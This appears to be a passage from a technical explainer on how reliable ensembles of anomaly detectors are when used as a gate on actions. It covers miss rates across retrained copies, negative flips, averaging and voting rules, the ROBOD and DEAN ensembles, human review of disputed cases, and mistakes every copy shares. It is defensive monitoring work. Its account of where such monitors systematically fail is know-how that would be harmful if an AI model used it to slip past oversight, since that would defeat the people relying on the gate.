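Copy 13 misses 31% of the anomalies. The average miss rate across all 20 copies is only 4.5%, so the recipe would have passed a rule based on the average. Like the other copies, copy 13 flags about 1% of normal actions, because its threshold comes from its own scores. The company would not have noticed the problem without labelled anomalies.

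The other 19 copies all pass, but they don't all miss the same anomalies:

| Copies that miss the anomaly, of 19 | Anomalies | Misses in total |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 930 | 0 |
| 1 to 5 | 28 | 66 |
| 6 to 13 | 24 | 216 |
| 14 to 18 | 12 | 192 |
| All 19 | 6 | 114 |

The verdict flips for 64 of the 1,000 anomalies. Small data transfers to unfamiliar addresses make up 40 of those 64, but only 150 of the 1,000. The company now knows which kind of action the recipe handles unreliably.

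### A frozen copy passes and the recipe fails

For a frozen gate, the company picks copy 6, which missed the fewest anomalies. On the locked set, copy 6 misses 33 of 1,000 anomalies, up from 24 in the earlier test. An increase is expected because the earlier low count was partly luck. It also flags 104 of 10,000 normal actions. Both counts are within the rule's limits, so the company can release copy 6 with a reported miss rate of 3.3%, regardless of copy 13's results.

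If the company plans to rerun the recipe every month, the same results lead to a refusal. With 19 passes in 20 runs, the company can be 95% confident that at least 78% of future copies would pass, which is short of the declared 85%. If 22% of copies failed, a year of monthly reruns would produce two to three bad copies on average. The company can't drop copy 13 from the count, but it can either look for the cause, change the recipe and make 20 new runs with new seeds, or test every monthly copy on fresh anomalies before use.

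Even 20 passes would not have accounted for the new data that arrives each month. To measure the effect of a new sample, Prastalo and Jablonka (2026), in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, trained pairs of classifiers on separate bootstraps of the same training data for each of nine collections of molecules and materials. The two classifiers' accuracies differed by only 1.3 to 4.2 points on average, but they gave different labels to 8.0% to 21.8% of the test examples. These classifiers had small, labelled training sets, so the percentages may not apply to an anomaly detector.

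### Checking each later copy against the last

A negative flip is an input that the old model got right and the updated one gets wrong. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) points out that such flips can disrupt whatever depends on the model even when its average performance improves. To check for them, the owner needs to run both models on the same fixed set of cases.

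The company uses the 1,000 anomalies from the final test. The set it used to choose copy 6 would be unfair to any successor, because copy 6 did unusually well there. Next month's copy gives these results:

| | New copy catches | New copy misses |
|---|---:|---:|
| Old copy catches | 955 | 12 |
| Old copy misses | 15 | 18 |

The new copy misses 30 anomalies instead of 33, but 12 of the 30 are new misses. This meets the company's limit of 20 new misses. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes earlier work that constrains the rate of negative flips, which here are new misses, to zero or to a chosen constant. A limit of zero would block nearly every update here, because retraining with only the seed changed would produce about 11 new misses. Two of the 19 sound copies disagree on about 22 anomalies on average, and about half of those would be new misses.

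A person then reads the 12 cases. Eleven are small data transfers, which the detector was already known to catch unreliably, but one is an attempt to delete backups, which the original approval listed as an action the gate must stop. The company rejects the new copy despite its lower miss rate. The company should also run the same comparison on normal actions, add new incidents to the fixed set as they occur, and keep the set out of training.

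A check like this would suit the FDA's change plans. Healthcare Dive describes one of the agency's examples, an intensive-care alarm that the manufacturer retrains to reduce false alarms without lowering its sensitivity. The retrained alarm could keep its overall sensitivity and still miss some patients it used to detect.

### What averaging several copies can do

More trees can steady an isolation forest, and the nearest equivalent for a neural network is to average the scores of several trained copies. Suppose an input's score has variance σ² across copies and any two copies in the group have correlation ρ. The average of *m* copies contains *m* variances and *m*(*m* − 1) covariances, so its variance is

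$$\frac{1}{m^2}\left[m\sigma^2+m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2\right]=\sigma^2\left[\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{m}\right]$$

With five copies and a correlation of 0.5, this is 0.6σ², and the standard deviation falls by only 23%.

| Correlation | 5 copies | 20 copies | Unlimited copies |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 55% | 78% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 23% | 28% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 4% | 5% | 5% |

*Odds Law* (2026) states this limit as an effective number of independent voters, which cannot exceed 1/ρ for correlation ρ. At a correlation of 0.5, any number of copies is equivalent to at most two independent ones.

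The correlation ρ between copies depends on whether the training data vary as well as the seeds. Copies trained on the same reference set with independent seeds share that set's peculiarities, so ρ is the fraction of the variance that comes from the data. If the owner always trains on the same data, ρ is zero and averaging five copies cuts the standard deviation by 55%. If the owner collects new data each month, averaging reduces only the variance due to seeds, as adding trees to a forest does.

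Prastalo and Jablonka's experiments fit this account. On most datasets, averaging five networks with different starting weights but the same bootstrap of the data barely affected the number of labels that changed between retrainings. Giving each network its own bootstrap, a method called bagging, reduced the number of changed labels by 40% to 54% without reducing accuracy. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of bagging, because five bootstraps together contain about 99% of the available examples, compared with 63% for one, so two bagged groups were trained on almost the same data. The gain is likely to be smaller when a detector is retrained on entirely new data.

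Bagging can also cost accuracy, according to *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026), because each network sees fewer distinct examples.

Prastalo and Jablonka also trained two networks together on different bootstraps and penalised them for disagreeing. Using the same amount of compute, this reduced label changes by a further 45% (median) compared with bagging two networks. But the penalty that worked for small networks cut accuracy by 26 points on a large pretrained image network, so they had to choose a weaker penalty by checking accuracy on labelled data. An owner without labelled anomalies could easily end up with two networks that agree because both have become worse.

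### Average, majority or any objection

A gate with several copies of a detector has to combine their scores into one decision. Averaging takes into account how high each score is. In the earlier thermometer example, copies A and B each missed a different fault with an error of zero, but their average error is at least 4.5 for every fault, so a threshold of 4 would catch all three. The scores need a common scale, or the copy with the largest scores will dominate the average. One solution is to replace each score with its rank among that copy's scores on the calibration inputs.

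Voting avoids the problem of scale. Suppose three copies each miss 10% of anomalies and flag 1% of normal inputs:

| Rule | Miss rate, independent errors | Miss rate, identical errors | False-alarm rate, independent errors | False-alarm rate, identical errors |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Block if at least two object | 2.8% | 10% | 0.03% | 1% |
| Block if any objects | 0.1% | 10% | 3.0% | 1% |

The 2.8% is the chance that exactly two copies miss, 3 × 0.1² × 0.9, plus the chance that all three do, 0.1³.

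A majority vote can miss more anomalies when its members make different errors than when they make identical ones. Suppose three copies of a detector each miss 10 of 100 anomalies. If they all miss the same 10, the vote also misses 10, but if 15 anomalies are each missed by exactly two copies, the vote misses 15. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) notes that a majority vote can have a higher error rate than its average member, but never more than twice as high.

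The company can estimate the effect by drawing three of the 19 sound copies at random and using their stored verdicts. Its gate checks 100,000 normal actions a day. Suppose all three copies flag 800 of them, exactly two flag another 100, and exactly one flags another 400.

| Rule | Missed, of 1,000 anomalies | False alarms a day |
|---|---:|---:|
| One copy | 31 | 1,000 |
| Block if at least two object | 29 | 900 |
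| Block if any objects | 15 | 1,300 |

If the copies' errors were independent, the majority vote would have missed only about three anomalies instead of 29. The vote gains so little because most of the misses come from anomalies that many copies miss. Blocking when any copy objects halves the misses and stays within the company's 1.5% limit on false alarms. But a single copy with a lower threshold would also catch more anomalies, so the company should set every option to the same false-alarm rate, measured on normal data, before comparing them. *VSCOUT* (2026), which combines four alarm signals for process monitoring, supplements its formula with a check of the false-alarm rate on normal data because the signals are often correlated.

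Voting helps much more against collapsed runs like copy 13. If one run in 20 collapses, independently of the others, two or more copies will collapse in only 0.7% of groups of three. If one copy collapses, the majority vote misses at most the anomalies that one or both of the sound copies miss, about 42 of 1,000 in the example, which is still below 5%.

### ROBOD and later ensembles

In an early large study of this problem, *Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Deep Outlier Detection*, Ding, Zhao and Akoglu (2022) trained more than 35,000 models. They tested five deep detectors with 81 to 864 combinations of settings each, and repeated the runs with three random initialisations. The settings had a large effect on performance. With images of the handwritten digit 4 as normal data and other digits as anomalies, GANomaly's AUROC ranged from 0.17 to 0.96.

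GANomaly's average over all 162 settings had a standard deviation of only 0.005 across the three repeats, so the initialisation seemed to matter little. However, as with the graph detectors, such an average can hide unstable models. If the deviations were independent, the standard deviation for a single model would be about 0.065.

Ding and colleagues then built ROBOD, which averages the scores of autoencoders with different settings so that nobody has to choose among them. On eight datasets, its AUROC had a standard deviation of at most 0.006 over three initialisations. Their main results table shows much larger figures for the other detectors, but those measure variation across settings, so the two can't be compared. A fairer comparison, on heart-monitoring data, varies the settings of every method:

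| Detector | Mean AUROC | Standard deviation across settings |
|---|---:|---:|
| ROBOD | 0.936 | 0.004 |
| RandNet (autoencoders with the same settings) | 0.892 | 0.053 |
| Single autoencoder | 0.877 | 0.077 |
| Isolation forest | 0.941 | 0.009 |

ROBOD was much steadier than a single autoencoder, but the isolation forest did slightly better on these data with a fraction of the computation. Training all of ROBOD's members separately took 6.7 hours on the digit images. Sharing weights between members reduced this to 75 minutes, and training each on a tenth of the data brought it down to 37 minutes.

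Weight sharing may make ROBOD's members too similar. ROBOD builds on BatchEnsemble, in which each member rescales one shared set of weights. In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026) found that BatchEnsemble's members were nearly identical on a simple digit task. On the harder task of telling photographs of house numbers from familiar images, BatchEnsemble had an AUROC of 0.888, compared with 0.893 for a single network and 0.924 for separately trained networks. The separately trained networks also varied less across seeds, with a 95% interval over five seeds less than half as wide as the single network's. This is a reason to check ROBOD's diversity, but it doesn't prove that ROBOD has none, because the study tested image classifiers and ROBOD's members also differ in depth and width.

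Klüttermann, Katzke and Müller (2025), in *Unsupervised Surrogate Anomaly Detection*, took the opposite approach and combined 100 small, separately trained networks. Each network in their detector, DEAN, learns to output 1 for every normal input, and the network's deviation from its usual output counts towards the anomaly score. Over ten runs on each of 121 datasets, DEAN's results varied less than those of the autoencoder and Deep SVDD. A single network took less than nine seconds to train on a typical dataset, and 13 networks came within 2% of the performance of 100.

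By contrast, adding members to a group of autoencoders or Deep SVDD networks barely changed the average AUROC. Klüttermann and colleagues suggest that these larger networks are too alike. When Ding and colleagues grouped Deep SVDD networks with different settings, AUROC rose from 0.82 for the average member to 0.93 for the group. The datasets differ, but together the two results suggest that an owner should vary the settings as well as the seed.

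### Sending disputed inputs to people

The gate can send disagreements between copies to a reviewer instead of settling them by a vote. Disagreement directly measures how fragile a verdict is, whereas high anomaly scores were a poor guide to fragility. Prastalo and Jablonka ranked test examples by how much retrained classifiers disagreed on them. With one extra retraining, the most disputed 30% of examples contained 48% to 83% of all label changes. With ten classifiers the share was 58% to 100%, though this is a best case because the same ten seem to define the changes.

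Reviewing 30% of inputs is impractical for a busy gate. The company's three copies disagree on far fewer, 500 of the 100,000 normal actions each day. At two minutes each, reviewing them takes about 17 hours a day, enough work for two full-time reviewers. Suppose 20 anomalous actions also arrive each day. Compared with a majority vote, reviewers who made no mistakes would reduce misses from 29 to 15 per 1,000 anomalies. They would catch about two more anomalies each week and read about 3,500 normal actions to do so. This may be worthwhile if one missed action could destroy the company's data, but people who see so few real anomalies may start to overlook them.

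A detector can pass some inputs to a stronger model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a probe that handles most inputs itself and passes fewer than 10% to a large language model. The combination missed fewer harmful inputs than the large model alone. The detector's owner would have to include both the probe and the language model in the stability test, because either may change.

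### When every copy makes the same mistake

Six of the company's 1,000 anomalies escaped all 19 sound copies. Voting or averaging the verdicts would not catch them, and no reviewer would see them, because the copies agree. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) gives the same warning about networks that replace engineering simulations.

Even models from different developers can share mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when several language models got a multiple-choice question wrong, an average of 87% of them chose the same wrong answer. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. Copies of one detector have more in common than these models do.

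To catch the six anomalies, the company has to change something that all its copies share. It could record other features of each action, add a detector of a different kind, or train on labelled examples of such attacks. It must remove any anomalies used in training from the test set and do another 20 runs with the new recipe.
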